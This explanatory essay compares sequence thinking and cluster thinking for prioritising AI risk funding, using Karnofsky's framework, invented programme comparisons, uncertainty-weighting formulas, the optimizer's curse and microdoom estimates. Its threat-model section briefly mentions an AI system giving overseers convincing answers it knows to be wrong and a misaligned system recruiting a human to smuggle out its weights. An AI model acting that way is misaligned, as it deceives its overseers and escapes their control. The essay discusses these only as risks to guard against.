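# Cluster thinking and sequence thinking in setting priorities for AI risk work

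## Two ways of weighing a decision about AI risk

Sequence thinking and cluster thinking are two ways of choosing between options when nobody can measure the results in advance. A sequence thinker builds a single model, makes a best guess on each key question, and accepts whatever the guesses imply. A cluster thinker looks at the same choice from several angles, such as a causal model, expert opinion and how similar projects turned out. She notes which option each angle supports and weighs these conclusions, limiting how far any uncertain one can move the decision.

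Holden Karnofsky introduced the terms "sequence thinking" and "cluster thinking" in June 2014 in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*, an essay on the blog of GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded. GiveWell tries to find where a dollar does the most good, and he wanted to explain why it did not convert every kind of good into one number and fund whatever scored highest. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, now has a topic page for his definitions, *Sequence vs. cluster thinking*, and people who choose between AI safety projects use the two terms to describe their disagreements.

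AI risk is hard to assess with either style of thinking. An AI catastrophe on the scale these projects are meant to prevent has never happened, so there is no record of which preventive measures work. The claimed stakes go as high as human extinction, and most of the probabilities in an estimate are personal judgements.

### Threat models

A threat model is a specific account of how AI would cause a catastrophe. In *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Rohin Shah divides a threat model into a development model, which describes how people come to build very powerful AI, and a risk model, which describes how that AI leads to disaster. When he gave the talk, he said the field did not yet have compelling examples of either. Researchers use threat models to choose their work. In *Clarifying AI X-risk* (2022), DeepMind's safety team sorted published threat models by the technical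 cause of the disaster and the path that leads to it, hoping to pick better research projects.

Three families of threat model come up often.

- **Misalignment:** an AI system knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of its own strategy, has the example of a system that gives its overseers convincing answers it knows to be wrong.
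- **Misuse:** a person turns a system that works exactly as designed to a harmful end. Bioweapons are among the examples in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025).
- **Gradual disempowerment:** people hand so many decisions over to AI systems that they can no longer take them back, without any single attack. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists this as a pathway of its own.

The families of threat models overlap. For instance, a misaligned system might recruit a human accomplice to smuggle out its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. But the families differ enough that work against one may do nothing against another. Targeted work is useful mainly if a particular threat model is right. A method for catching deceptive systems, for example, is of little use if the danger comes from a person with a pathogen. General work, such as better security at AI companies or independent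 testing, helps somewhat under many threat models but may not be decisive under any.

Someone with a budget therefore has to decide how much to trust a threat model before deciding what to fund. Which style of thinking better protects that decision from overconfidence in a threat model? And does cluster thinking lead people to hedge by spreading their effort over several threat models, without anyone having argued that this is better than concentrating it?

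### Karnofsky's two charities

Karnofsky explains the styles with a choice between two charities. Charity A vaccinates children against rotavirus, and Charity B does basic research meant to improve the odds that humanity will one day colonise space.

His sequence thinker estimates the lives each charity saves per dollar, then marks the estimates down. The estimate for Charity A is cut by 50 percent because its costs may be understated and its evidence overstated, and by another 50 percent for doubts about the organisation. The estimate for Charity B takes successive cuts of 95 percent because the calculation is speculative, 75 percent for doubts about the organisation, 80 percent because experts seem to prefer Charity A, and 95 percent because charities like A have a better record as a class. Charity B still has the higher estimate after these cuts.

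The four markdowns leave Charity B with 1/8,000 of its original estimate and Charity A with 1/4. Charity B therefore wins whenever its raw estimate is more than 2,000 times as large as Charity A's, which can easily happen if the estimate counts the future population of other planets. The markdowns look severe, but the sequence thinker guessed them too, and their size doesn't depend on the size of the estimate they are meant to reduce.

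Karnofsky's cluster thinker has the same information. The calculation for Charity A looks good and probably isn't badly wrong, which is a major point for A. The calculation for Charity B also looks good, and B still leads after every adjustment, but the estimate is so uncertain that this counts only a little in B's favour. Charity A seems the better organisation, experts seem to favour it, and charities of its kind have the better record. The cluster thinker is fairly confident in each of those signals and chooses Charity A.

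A perspective is any method that can be used on its own to judge an option. It can be a detailed causal model or a generalization as crude as "plans like this one have usually gone badly".

Robustness is how likely a conclusion is to survive more information and better models, or in Karnofsky's words, the "odds that my view would remain stable on this point." He warns that it is not the same as precision. His technical supplement, *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (2014), compares two bets. The first pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads, so it is worth $50. The second pays $100 if a business goes public. The investor knows almost nothing about the business, guesses a 60 percent chance, and lowers the guess to 50 percent to be careful, so the estimated value is also $50. Most people would feel that the two bets deserve different treatment, and Karnofsky agrees.

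A cluster thinker sandboxes an uncertain perspective by limiting its influence on a decision, however large the stakes it implies. In Karnofsky's example, a low-certainty argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty gets no more weight than an equally uncertain argument that it is ten times as promising. In a comment under the GiveWell essay, he said that extremely uncertain arguments can matter only a little, moderately certain ones can matter a lot when they concern something very important, and highly certain ones can settle everything. The cluster thinker keeps a speculative probability estimate but gives it less influence on the decision, and Karnofsky denied that sandboxing means replacing the estimate with a tiny one.

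Regression to normality means requiring stronger support for an argument the stranger its practical implications are. Karnofsky says it often accompanies cluster thinking but isn't a necessary part of it, and he suggests treating "what seems normal is good" as one more perspective to weigh. This principle counts against AI risk work, because the argument that a few hundred researchers should drop everything to prevent human extinction has very strange practical implications.

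### What the two styles share

Both of Karnofsky's imaginary donors use expected-value estimates, which multiply the worth of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. They also consider the same factors and differ only in how they combine them, so Karnofsky rejects the idea that the contrast is between calculation and gut feeling. When a calculation is robust enough, as in some science and engineering problems, the two styles reach the same conclusion because no other perspective is solid enough to overrule it.

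Pure examples are also rare. Karnofsky had contrasted GiveWell's approach with that of the Copenhagen Consensus, a project that ranks policies by cost and benefit. The commenter Ben Todd objected that the project looked to him like cluster thinking, because a panel of economists makes the final ranking and often departs from the benefit-cost ratios. Karnofsky replied that there are few if any cases of completely pure sequence thinking, and that the Copenhagen Consensus was about as close as one generally sees.

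In his GiveWell essay, Karnofsky still advises people to explore with sequence thinking, but to choose with cluster thinking. Laying out explicit steps makes the assumptions easier for other people to criticize, and it can lead to conclusions that convention would have kept people from reaching. He even thinks the world as a whole has a greater shortage of sequence thinking than of cluster thinking. In his experience, people who rely on sequence thinking ask naive questions at the start but end up understanding a subject more deeply, while cluster thinkers hold sensible views early and improve less with study. As a caution, he describes how he at first resisted some effective altruists' views about the most worrying global catastrophes because they looked to him like naive chains of logic, and later concluded that more research supported them than he had thought.

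Karnofsky prefers cluster thinking for the final choice among available options, mainly because sequence thinking is fragile. His example is the economist Robin Hanson's case for cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival. Hanson lists ten propositions and gives each a probability between 50 and 80 percent, which puts the overall chance between one in a thousand and one in nine. If just one of the ten deserved a probability of one in 100,000, or if Hanson left out a condition that unlikely, the answer is wrong by orders of magnitude. Karnofsky's claim is only about decisions, so a cluster thinker can pick the vaccination charity without any settled view on how likely space colonisation is.

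Much of this is, by his own account, one practitioner's impression of how he and his colleagues think. The claims about which style does better can be tested, at least partly, against what forecasters and funders have done.

### Three procedures that people confuse

Karnofsky's definition is ambiguous, and people have often talked past one another as a result. "Taking one's best guess on each question" can mean choosing the most likely answer and acting as if it were true, or it can mean settling on a probability and carrying it through the calculation. The vaccination example shows that he meant the second, but complaints about "sequence thinking" in AI safety are often about people who do the first.

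Best-guess planning means preparing for the most probable scenario. Single-model expected value instead averages an action's value over all the scenarios in one model, weighting each by its probability. An unlikely scenario still counts, and it counts heavily if the stakes are high enough. Unlike both, cluster thinking weighs several conclusions about what to do and limits the influence of the uncertain ones.

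A person can use several models without being a cluster thinker. In the comments under the essay, Nick Beckstead, a former GiveWell employee, described what he saw as the natural method for someone unsure which model is right, which is to multiply each model's expected value by the probability that the model is right and add the results. This is still single-model expected value, with the models themselves as the scenarios, and it has no sandbox to limit how much any one of them can affect the total. If a model with a 1 percent chance of being right puts a project at 10,000 times the usual value, it adds 100 to an average in which everything else contributes about 1. Karnofsky accepted the method for models of which exactly one can be true, but he thought real perspectives are seldom like that. For example, experts may doubt a project whose calculation looks good, and both facts are evidence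 about the project.

### An invented choice between two AI programmes

The two programmes here and all their numbers are invented. Programme T is targeted and develops a way to detect one kind of deception by AI systems. Programme G is general and builds testing and emergency procedures that would help somewhat against most dangers, including that kind of deception. The programmes cost the same, and a funder who can afford only one estimates the chance that each prevents a catastrophe. Each figure in the table is conditional on the lines above it being true.

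| | Programme T | Programme G |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI arrives in the period | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The threat is one the programme addresses | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| The work is ready in time | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| It averts the catastrophe | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| Product | 0.0012 | 0.000864 |

On these figures, T has about 1 chance in 830 of preventing a catastrophe and G about 1 in 1,160, which puts T ahead by 39 percent. The probability that advanced AI arrives doesn't affect the ranking, because it multiplies both sides equally. The ranking does depend on the 0.4 chance that T has the right threat. If that chance falls below 0.288, G comes out ahead. This threshold assumes that G's 0.8 doesn't change, because any probability T's threat loses goes to other threats that G also covers. If it goes to threats that neither programme covers, G's figure falls too, and T stays ahead until the chance that it has the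 right threat falls below 0.225.

Small errors could also erase T's lead. If each of T's last three factors is only 12 percent too high, G wins.

A best-guess planner reads the same table differently. Suppose that several rival threats share the remaining probability and none is as likely as T's. The planner then assumes that AI arrives, that T's threat is the real one, and that the work is ready, though the odds of readiness are only even. This leaves only 0.01 to compare with 0.002, so T looks five times as good. If new evidence cuts the probability of T's threat from 0.4 to 0.25, but G's figures don't change and T's threat remains the most likely one, the planner still funds T. The funder who computes expected value now gets 0.00075 for T and switches to G. The charge that sequence thinkers bet everything on one story therefore applies to the planner but not to the funder.

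That person can also overlook how well supported an estimate is. Suppose one funder has good evidence that the chance of T's threat is 0.4, while another has no idea whether it is 0.1 or 0.7 and uses the midpoint. Both write down 0.4 and get 0.0012, even though the first has better evidence, as in the example of the coin and the business.

Suppose the sequence thinker and the cluster thinker both know three facts that are not in the table. Reviewers with no stake in either programme prefer G. Earlier programmes built around a single predicted danger have often found that the danger took another form. G's team has delivered on time before, while T's is new. The sequence thinker uses these facts to discount T's value by, say, 20 percent, to 0.00096, which still leaves T ahead. The cluster thinker treats the table as one perspective. T leads in it by a margin that a modest change in one guess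 would erase, and she gives it modest weight. The other three perspectives support G, and she trusts them somewhat more, so she funds G.

T's director then says the last factor should be 0.1, ten times the old figure. In the single model, T is now worth almost fourteen times as much as G, so a 20 percent discount doesn't affect the choice. The cluster thinker asks where the 0.1 came from. If the argument behind it is as speculative as the one behind 0.01, she stays with G. If outside teams have tried the method and it worked, she may well change her mind, because both the estimate and her confidence in it have risen. This is what Karnofsky means when he tells people that they will persuade him by reducing the uncertainty around an argument, and that a lack of visible flaws isn't enough.

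Unlike the table, her verdict could count the same reason twice. If the reviewers prefer G because they know how earlier single-danger programmes fared, two of her three reasons are really one. Owen Cotton-Barratt raised a version of this problem in the comments under the GiveWell essay, pointing out that adding a slight variant of a model can shift the combined answer although nobody has learned much. Karnofsky agreed that the best remedy is to keep track of which perspectives are independent. In practice that is hard to do, and harder for someone else to check.

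The cluster thinker has also ended up with the programme that covers most threats. In effect she has hedged, but only because the perspectives she happened to consult led her to that programme. Nobody in the story argued that hedging was the better policy. If the reviewers and the record had supported T, the same procedure would have put all the money on one threat model.

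## How much weight an uncertain argument should get

The cluster thinker who funded programme G gave the table "modest weight", which is vague. Karnofsky tried to quantify this kind of weight in the technical supplement to his GiveWell essay. He wrote it so that technically minded readers could criticize his reasoning, warned that the model might be badly flawed, and later told a critic that it might never be fit for real decisions. Working through the formula is still useful because it shows what sandboxing assumes.

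### The combination rule

Suppose a funder has several crude models for judging an action, and model i estimates the action's expected value as e_i. She can't know what the model would estimate if someone filled in the missing considerations and corrected the bad guesses, but on average she expects the corrected estimate to equal e_i. The standard deviation u_i describes how far from e_i it might be. A small u_i means the estimate is robust.

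The uncertainty u_i is different from the spread of possible outcomes. Karnofsky gives the example of a naive investor who makes a hundred investments. Several may bring enormous gains, but Karnofsky would still put the expected value of each one below zero. Similarly, a safety programme can have only one chance in a thousand of mattering and still have a small u_i, if there is good evidence for that probability.

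Now assume that each corrected figure follows a normal distribution, the bell curve, with its centre at e_i and standard deviation u_i, and that the models' errors are uncorrelated. The height of model i's curve at a value x is proportional to exp(−(x − e_i)²/2u_i²). Multiplying the curves adds the exponents, and the product peaks where the sum of (x − e_i)/u_i² is zero. Solving for x gives the rule:

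Combined estimate = Σ(e_i/u_i²) / Σ(1/u_i²)

Here Σ means the sum over all the models. Each estimate gets a weight of 1/u_i², so doubling a model's uncertainty cuts its weight to a quarter. Colin Rust, a commenter on the GiveWell essay, pointed out that the rule doesn't depend on the bell curves. If the errors are uncorrelated and the variances are finite, this weighted average has the smallest variance of any, whatever the shape of the distributions. Karnofsky had left out the condition that the errors be uncorrelated and added it after Rust's comment.

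This example, also with invented figures, measures T's advantage over G in arbitrary units, with positive numbers favouring T. The causal chain behind T gives +10 with u = 20, and the track record of similar programmes gives −1 with u = 2. Each estimate is weighted by 1/u², so the track record's weight of 1/4 is a hundred times the causal chain's 1/400. The combined estimate is −0.89, so the funder picks G.

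Suppose T's team spends a year testing the links in the chain, and u falls from 20 to 4 while the chain's estimate stays at +10. The combined estimate rises to +1.2, which favors T. The switch to T happens when the chain's u drops below about 6.3. A funder who looked only at the chain would have chosen T both before and after the testing.

### When the claim gets bigger

T's director now says the advantage is 1,000, not 10. The result depends on whether and how the funder changes u for that estimate. The track record stays at −1 with u = 2 in every row of this table.

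| Advantage according to the chain | The chain's u | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | −0.89 |
| 10 | 4 | +1.2 |
| 1,000 | 20 | +8.9 |
| 1,000 | 200 | −0.90 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | −1.0 |

If u stays at 20, the claim of 1,000 wins easily, because for a fixed u the combined estimate rises linearly with the claim, with no ceiling. If u rises to 200, the claim of 1,000 has almost the same effect as the claim of 10 had. This is sandboxing as Karnofsky defined it, and it requires the funder to let the uncertainty grow with the square root of the claim. If u grows in proportion to the claim, to 2,000, the larger claim moves the result less than the smaller one did. A director whose u is always twice her claim would do best to claim an advantage of about 0.4, which brings the combined estimate to +0.2, and any claim above 1 would lose her the grant.

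The rule limits large claims only if uncertainty grows with the size of the claim, as it often should. People usually reach a figure like 1,000 by multiplying the result of the same uncertain argument by a bigger stake, such as the number of people who might live in the future, and that multiplies the possible error by the same factor. But this growth in uncertainty isn't built into the formula, so it depends on the funder's judgement.

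Karnofsky applied this reasoning to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for a little money and promises an astronomically large benefit in return. He would happily pay $1 for a reliable 10/N chance of saving N lives, however large N is, but would refuse a stranger who merely claims to offer the same. In his model, the stranger's promise is so uncertain that it has almost no weight beside a modest belief that giving money to strangers is rarely a good idea, so refusing doesn't require an infinitesimal probability that the stranger is honest. He objects most to people who say they aren't confident enough to put the probability below one in a million, multiply that by 10^50 lives, and conclude that a donation saves 10^44 lives in expectation, because they have gone from confusion to near-certainty about something very surprising.

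He didn't think this was enough to dismiss AI risk. He had long considered reducing global catastrophic risks a promising cause, and he accepted the rule of thumb that people should take precautions against the most threatening risks they can think of. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk, reviewed the supplement and asked him to add that it believed it was working on a high-probability risk.

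### Medians, means and fat tails

Karnofsky also published a worked example that combines three models whose distributions have very fat tails, which means that extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve. He reported the results as expected values, but they were medians. An expected value is the mean, or average, of a distribution, while the median is its middle value.

Cotton-Barratt noticed this, and Karnofsky added a note and posted both sets of figures in the comments on the GiveWell essay. His first model had a median of 22,545 and a mean of about 156 billion. The three models combined had a median of 961 and a mean of 5,289. In one variant of the example, the combined median and mean were 896 and 5,310, almost unchanged, and in another they were 6,569 and 11,674. Karnofsky took this as confirmation that the result changes little when a model is made wildly more optimistic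 and more uncertain, but changes a lot when it is made more robust. Cotton-Barratt thought the wild model had more than doubled the mean, but in the posted figures the mean doubled only in the variant whose median also rose.

His other technical complaint is stronger. The supplement allowed two ways of combining distributions, multiplying them or taking their geometric mean (for two distributions, the square root of the product). With bell curves both give the same best estimate, but with fat tails they can differ badly. The geometric mean of an ordinary distribution and one so vague that it is almost flat is roughly the square root of the ordinary one. If the ordinary curve falls off as 1/x², its square root falls off as 1/x, so slowly that the mean can climb without limit. A model that was supposed to be too vague to matter can then raise the expected value enormously. Jacob Steinhardt,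 who had helped Karnofsky with the model, conceded the point. They had written the relevant paragraph for multiplication and forgotten to change it.

This matters for AI risk work because most of its claimed value lies in a few extreme outcomes. A funder who cares about the typical result of her choice can use medians and rely on the sandbox, but one who wants the highest expected value has to check how her method treats extreme outcomes.

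### Two readings of one quantity, or two rival hypotheses

Beckstead's objection can be shown with two models, one giving an estimate of 1,000 with u = 10 and the other 10,000 with u = 100. Karnofsky's rule combines them into an estimate of 1,089. Beckstead thought the second model should dominate, since anyone who trusts it is almost certain that the value is far above 1,000. If the two models are equally probable and exactly one is right, the expected value is 5,500.

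Karnofsky defended the combined estimate of 1,089. The second model gives almost no probability to a value of 1,000, which is 90 standard deviations from that model's mean, but the first gives even less to 10,000, which is 900 standard deviations from its own. He attributed the strange result to how little the two distributions overlap.

That lack of overlap should worry a funder more than it worried him. If the stated uncertainties were right, two estimates of the same quantity would typically differ by about 100, and these differ by 9,000. Cotton-Barratt said that in such a case the truth probably doesn't lie in the middle and that one of the models is badly wrong. Yet Karnofsky's rule gives the combined estimate an uncertainty of about 10, slightly smaller than either model's alone, even though the two models contradict each other.

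The same check works on the choice between T and G. A chain at +10 with u = 20 and a record at −1 with u = 2 differ by 11, which is well within their combined uncertainty. A chain at 1,000 with u still at 20 is about 50 standard deviations from the record, so the funder shouldn't act on the +8.9 in the table. Either the record doesn't apply to T or the 1,000 is wrong, and she should find out which before she funds anything.

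The choice of method can reverse the result. If she treats the chain and the record as rival hypotheses, T wins whenever the chain has more than a 1 in 11 chance of being right. If the chain gives 1,000, a chance of 1 in 1,000 is enough. Under Karnofsky's rule, T loses in both cases, provided that u grows with the claim.

Karnofsky accepted using probabilities for a set of models when exactly one of them can be true, and rival threat models nearly meet that condition. A funder can therefore use probabilities to calculate T's value across the threat models, then use Karnofsky's weights to compare the result with the record of earlier programmes, which gives a second, cruder estimate of that value.

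### Adding effects and averaging estimates

Beckstead's second example was an action that could conceivably cause a nuclear meltdown. Suppose refusing to do it would be weird, rude and against company policy, and the only reason to refuse is a rough argument about the meltdown. He wanted a procedure in which that single uncertain but important argument can outweigh the other reasons.

Karnofsky's rule fails this test if someone applies it mechanically. If the three small reasons each get −1 with u = 1, and the meltdown argument gets +1,000 with u = 2,000, the combined estimate is −1.0, so the small reasons outweigh the meltdown. The mistake is to average them. The rudeness of a refusal is one small cost of refusing and is compatible with a meltdown, so the funder should add the effects and get 997. The rule is only for perspectives that each estimate the value of the whole action, which is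 how Karnofsky defined a model. Expert opinion about T qualifies, but the fact that T's office is badly run is one cost among others, unless the funder uses it to predict how the whole programme will turn out.

Robert Wiblin, another commenter on the GiveWell essay, objected to the sandbox itself. In his example, people believe the solar system is all there is, and a charity promoting space colonisation scores 5 out of 5 for potential impact but still loses overall to a charity that helps people now. Astronomers then discover that the universe is 10^22 times larger, but the decision stays the same because the score is already at its maximum. Wiblin conjectured that cluster thinking improves the median outcome and the accuracy of yes-or-no judgements, but may lower the average outcome because its rare failures happen when the stakes are highest.

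In an invented series of 100 decisions, an uncertain argument favours an unusual project each time. In 99 cases the argument is mistaken and following it wastes 1 unit. In the remaining case it is right and following it gains 500. A funder who always sandboxes the argument is right 99 times but neither gains nor loses anything, while one who always follows it is right only once but ends 401 units ahead. If the 500 was exaggerated and the real gain is 50, the funder who follows the argument ends 49 units behind.

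Karnofsky disagreed with the conjecture and thought that sequence thinking leads to plainly irrational choices, not merely ones that usually fail. His example was a drunk person who has worked out that jumping from a height has a high expected value. The disagreement depends on whether large claimed stakes are a sign of large real stakes, and neither man had data on that.

Carl Shulman's comment describes a way to avoid some of the huge numbers without a sandbox. He suspected that when one cause beats another by many orders of magnitude, often someone has explored the maximum gains for only one of them. An analyst may count future generations for one cause only, or assume that one charity will lobby governments while the other pays for direct services. If she makes the most ambitious case for every leading option, he argued, they won't be ten orders of magnitude apart, though some may turn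 out to do harm.

Uneven accounting can also mislead a cluster thinker, in the opposite direction. The well-tested chain, +10 with u = 4, won T the grant with a combined estimate of +1.2. If someone then counts future generations and multiplies the chain's figures by 100, to +1,000 with u = 400, but leaves the record at −1 with u = 2, the combined estimate drops to −0.97 and G wins. But both programmes aim to prevent the same catastrophe, so the larger stakes apply to the record as well. With the record at −100 and u = 200, the combined estimate is +120 and T wins again. Karnofsky accepted that Shulman's method would bring estimates closer together, but doubted that it would bring them close enough, because guesses about the indirect effects of bednets or the odds of averting extinction, for example, can still outweigh everything else.

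### Ten reasons that count as fewer than two

The uncertainties in the rule are guesses too, and a funder can pick them to suit the answer she wants. In the first comparison of T and G, she could defend setting the chain's u at 5, which gives +0.5, or at 10, which gives −0.6.

Helen Toner raised the informal version of this worry in the comments on the GiveWell essay. Someone who holds a view for many half-conscious reasons looks very much like someone who answers each refuted argument by bringing up a new one. Beckstead was as worried about his own rationalising as about other people's. If he had ten arguments and a critic refuted one, he might say that nine were left, and few critics have the patience to refute several at once. His remedy was to re-examine the remaining arguments whenever one fared badly. Karnofsky admitted that he often mistakes each kind of thinker for the other, and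 that when someone could be either, he gives their view an intermediate weight until he knows more. He agreed that the transparency of sequence thinking may help here, provided the thinker seeks out criticism.

Correlation explains why Beckstead's remedy is a good one. Suppose n perspectives have the same uncertainty u, and the correlation between the errors of any two is r. The variance of their average is (u²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r). With no correlation this is u²/n, so n correlated perspectives reduce uncertainty as much as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Ten perspectives correlated at 0.6 are equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.6), or about 1.6, independent ones. Adding more barely helps, since at this correlation even a thousand are equivalent to fewer than 1.7.

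A funder might consult ten reviewers who all learned about AI risk from the same few essays. Their opinions would give her hardly more information than those of two independent reviewers. If one of the ten turns out to have relied on a bad argument, the others probably did too, so the nine remaining opinions should give her little reassurance.

The near-duplicate models that Cotton-Barratt warned about can reverse a decision. If the chain gives +10 with u = 8 and the record gives −1 with u = 2, the combined estimate is −0.35. If the funder then adds a slight variant of the chain as a third model, also at +10 with u = 8, and treats the errors as uncorrelated, the estimate becomes +0.22, which favors T. Rust gave the formula that corrects this, which replaces the separate uncertainties with a covariance matrix V, a table of how the models' errors vary together. The combined estimate is Σ W_ij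 e_j / Σ W_ij, summed over all i and j, where W_ij are the entries of the inverse of V. With a correlation of 0.95 between the two chains, the estimate falls to −0.34.

The funder still has to supply the correlations, and for arguments about future AI there are no past errors to measure them from. Karnofsky's two methods amount to extreme guesses about the correlations. Multiplying the distributions treats the models as independent, while the geometric mean assumes high dependence. If ten models agree and each has uncertainty u, multiplying cuts the combined uncertainty to about u/3, while the geometric mean leaves it at u.

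### The optimizer's curse

A funder who compares many options faces a further distortion, even when every estimate is unbiased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that someone who always picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated. An option can rank first because it is good or because its estimate happens to be too high, and the highest estimate is usually at least a little too high.

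Suppose a funder estimates the value of ten programmes, each truly worth 1, with independent normal errors that have a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest of the ten estimates is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the true value, according to the figures from Smith and Winkler that Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. If she funds the programme with the highest estimate, she will therefore expect a value of about 1 + 1.54 × 0.5 = 1.77 on average, which is 77 percent more than she will get. With three programmes, she would expect about 43 percent more.

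The winner's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's estimate, and the winner's true value is at most as high as the best option's. So the winner's overestimate is at least as large as the best option's, which averages zero because the estimates are unbiased.

The curse weakens when the options really differ, though less quickly than Smith and Winkler first thought. Their *Correction* (2007) fixed a simulation error in the original paper. When three options have true values one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, not the 0.22 first reported. The funder still picks the best option 73 percent of the time. Disappointment doesn't mean the choice was wrong, and if all the estimates are equally uncertain, the highest one is still the best bet.

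Unequal uncertainty makes the optimizer's curse dangerous when choosing among AI projects. Suppose two programmes are both truly worth 1, but the estimate for the familiar one has an error of 0.5 and the estimate for the speculative one has an error of 2. Each will have the higher estimate half the time. The familiar programme's estimate averages 1.10 when it is the higher of the two, while the speculative programme's averages 2.55, more than twice its true value.

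Errors that the options share don't cause this problem. Ben-Haim's notes include Smith and Winkler's example of several strategies for one research project that all depend on the same probability of technical success. A mistake in that probability moves all the estimates together without favoring any one of them. For T and G, the shared factor is the 0.6 chance that advanced AI arrives. The curse comes from errors in the factors that differ, above all the chance that T's threat is the right one.

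Cluster thinking gives some protection because a lucky error in one perspective isn't enough for a programme to win. If the funder averages four independent perspectives on each of the ten programmes, each with an error of 0.5, the winner's average estimate falls from 1.77 to 1.39. If the errors are correlated at 0.6, it falls only to 1.64.

### Where a prior would come from

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy. The funder starts with a prior, a distribution that describes how good such programmes usually are, combines it with each estimate, and ranks the programmes by the results. For normal distributions, this is Karnofsky's rule with the prior as one more model. The results depend heavily on the prior. If the programmes typically have a value of 1 with a spread of 0.25, the winning estimate of 1.77 shrinks to 1.15. If the spread is 1, it shrinks only to 1.62.

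Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI, called this solution "rather straightforward" in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, by a former GiveWell research analyst, disputes this. It borrows the term "wrong-way reduction" from the writer David Chapman, who uses it for replacing a hard problem with a simple method that requires something nobody has. Here, the method requires data to build a prior. An organisation can build one if it has recorded many past estimates and measured what the same projects achieved, but people choosing between causes such as AI risk usually have neither kind of data.

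They use what the analyst calls hazy probabilities in place of data. For example, the analyst tries to estimate the odds that someone will develop whole-brain emulation, the simulation of a human brain on a computer, within the analyst's lifetime. The analyst first guesses 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, and compromises on 1 in 1,000. Someone who makes many such guesses and funds whatever comes out highest will probably select some causes because of errors in the guesses.

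The criticism also applies to Karnofsky, who had said in an earlier essay that his prior was an intuition he could rarely turn into an explicit calculation. The analyst replies that anyone who can describe a prior can calculate with it, so an intuition that resists calculation isn't a prior, and that Karnofsky's method is ordinary critical thinking under a mathematical name. This seems right about the word "prior", but it weakens cluster thinking less, since the analyst also recommends looking at an opportunity through several models and surveying experts who think differently. The analyst further recommends putting society in a good position to handle problems whose probabilities nobody can estimate. For AI risk, that is an argument for general work such as programme G, and it doesn't depend on which perspectives a funder consulted.

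In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd and colleagues (2026) test a way of shrinking estimates at Meta. They report that it reduced bias more than existing methods did, even when some of its assumptions were badly wrong. A company that runs a great many comparisons can check such a method against results, but nobody can do this for programmes meant to prevent an AI catastrophe.

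GiveWell's practice lies between these two situations. Adam Salisbury, a researcher there, explains that staff correct the inputs of their models instead of applying a formal prior. One trial found that treating children for intestinal worms raised their adult income by 10 percent. GiveWell multiplies that effect by 0.13, because nobody has replicated it and it looks too large given the small effects on schooling. For a malaria programme with better trials, GiveWell takes the published effect more or less at face value. Noah Haber, a critic, proposed ranking programmes by a low point in each estimate's range, such as the 20th percentile. GiveWell declined because its inputs already reflect its scepticism, and a second penalty would move the estimates further from what it believes. Salisbury concedes that nobody at GiveWell knows whether the corrections make the figures more accurate.

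### An estimate in microdooms

Estimates of what an AI safety researcher achieves have most of these problems. Some people state these estimates in microdooms, where one microdoom is a one-in-a-million reduction in the probability of an existential catastrophe. In these units, the invented programme T is worth 1,200 and G is worth 864. One estimate of a researcher's impact starts with a field of 350 people and uses three simple models.

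| Model | Main assumption | Microdooms averted per person |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | A field of 100,000 people would cut the risk by 20 percentage points, along a logarithmic curve | 49 for the next person |
| Unequal impact | The present field cuts the risk by 10 points, and a tenth of its people do 90 percent of the good | 286 on average, 31 for the median person |
| Straight line | Growth from 350 to 10,000 people cuts the risk by 10 points | 10 for each added person |

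By this estimate, one more professional averts at least one microdoom. With 8 billion people alive, one microdoom equals 8,000 present lives, or $40 million at $5,000 a life.

The figure of 286 is the assumed 10 points divided by 350 people, so it contains no evidence about what any of them did. It is also an average, while someone deciding whether to join the field needs to know what one more person adds. A reader made this objection to *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety*, another attempt at the same question, saying that 500 people probably have much more than half the chance of success that 1,000 would have. The diminishing-returns model supports this objection, since its first 350 people average about 290 microdooms each and the next person adds 49.

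If 10^36 people could one day live in the Milky Way, averting a microdoom is worth 10^30 expected lives, and almost any positive estimate of a researcher's impact beats any charity that helps people now. Two funders who disagree wildly about the size of the future can still compare AI projects in microdooms, because the size of the future multiplies the value of every project equally. But they need to agree on how long the dangerous period will last. If both expect a project to cut the risk by the same amount over the next decade, but one thinks the danger will last a hundred times as long, their estimates of the microdooms it averts can differ a hundredfold.

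The three models agree, but they all assume that a field of some size removes 10 or 20 points of risk, so if that assumption fails, all three fail together. If there is a 95 percent chance that the field can't affect the outcome at all, the straight-line figure falls from 10 microdooms to 0.5, below the supposed minimum. At the estimate's own rate, half a microdoom is still worth $20 million, so the case for joining the field could hold despite an error of that size. The choice between T and G could not, because T leads by only 39 percent.

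## When uncertainty about threats is a reason to spread effort

The funder choosing between programmes T and G could also split her money. If half a grant has half the effect, giving each programme half yields a 0.001032 chance of preventing a catastrophe, while giving T everything yields a 0.0012 chance. Splitting the money therefore lowers her expected impact by 14 percent, even though she doubts most of the numbers in her table. Doubt about which threat is real justifies hedging only if something else is also true, most often that each extra dollar does less good than the one before.

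### Constant returns

Suppose a funder gives three threat models, A, B and C, probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent. Suppose also that exactly one of them is right, and that money spent against the other two achieves nothing. With constant returns, the expected value of her budget is 0.5a + 0.3b + 0.2c, where a, b and c are the shares she spends on each threat. Moving a dollar from B to A replaces 0.3 with 0.5 however much A already has, so she should give A everything. That is worth 0.5, on a scale where 1 means the whole budget went to the real threat. A 50/30/20 split is worth 0.38 and an even split 0.33.

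Being unsure of the probabilities themselves changes nothing, because only their averages enter the sum.

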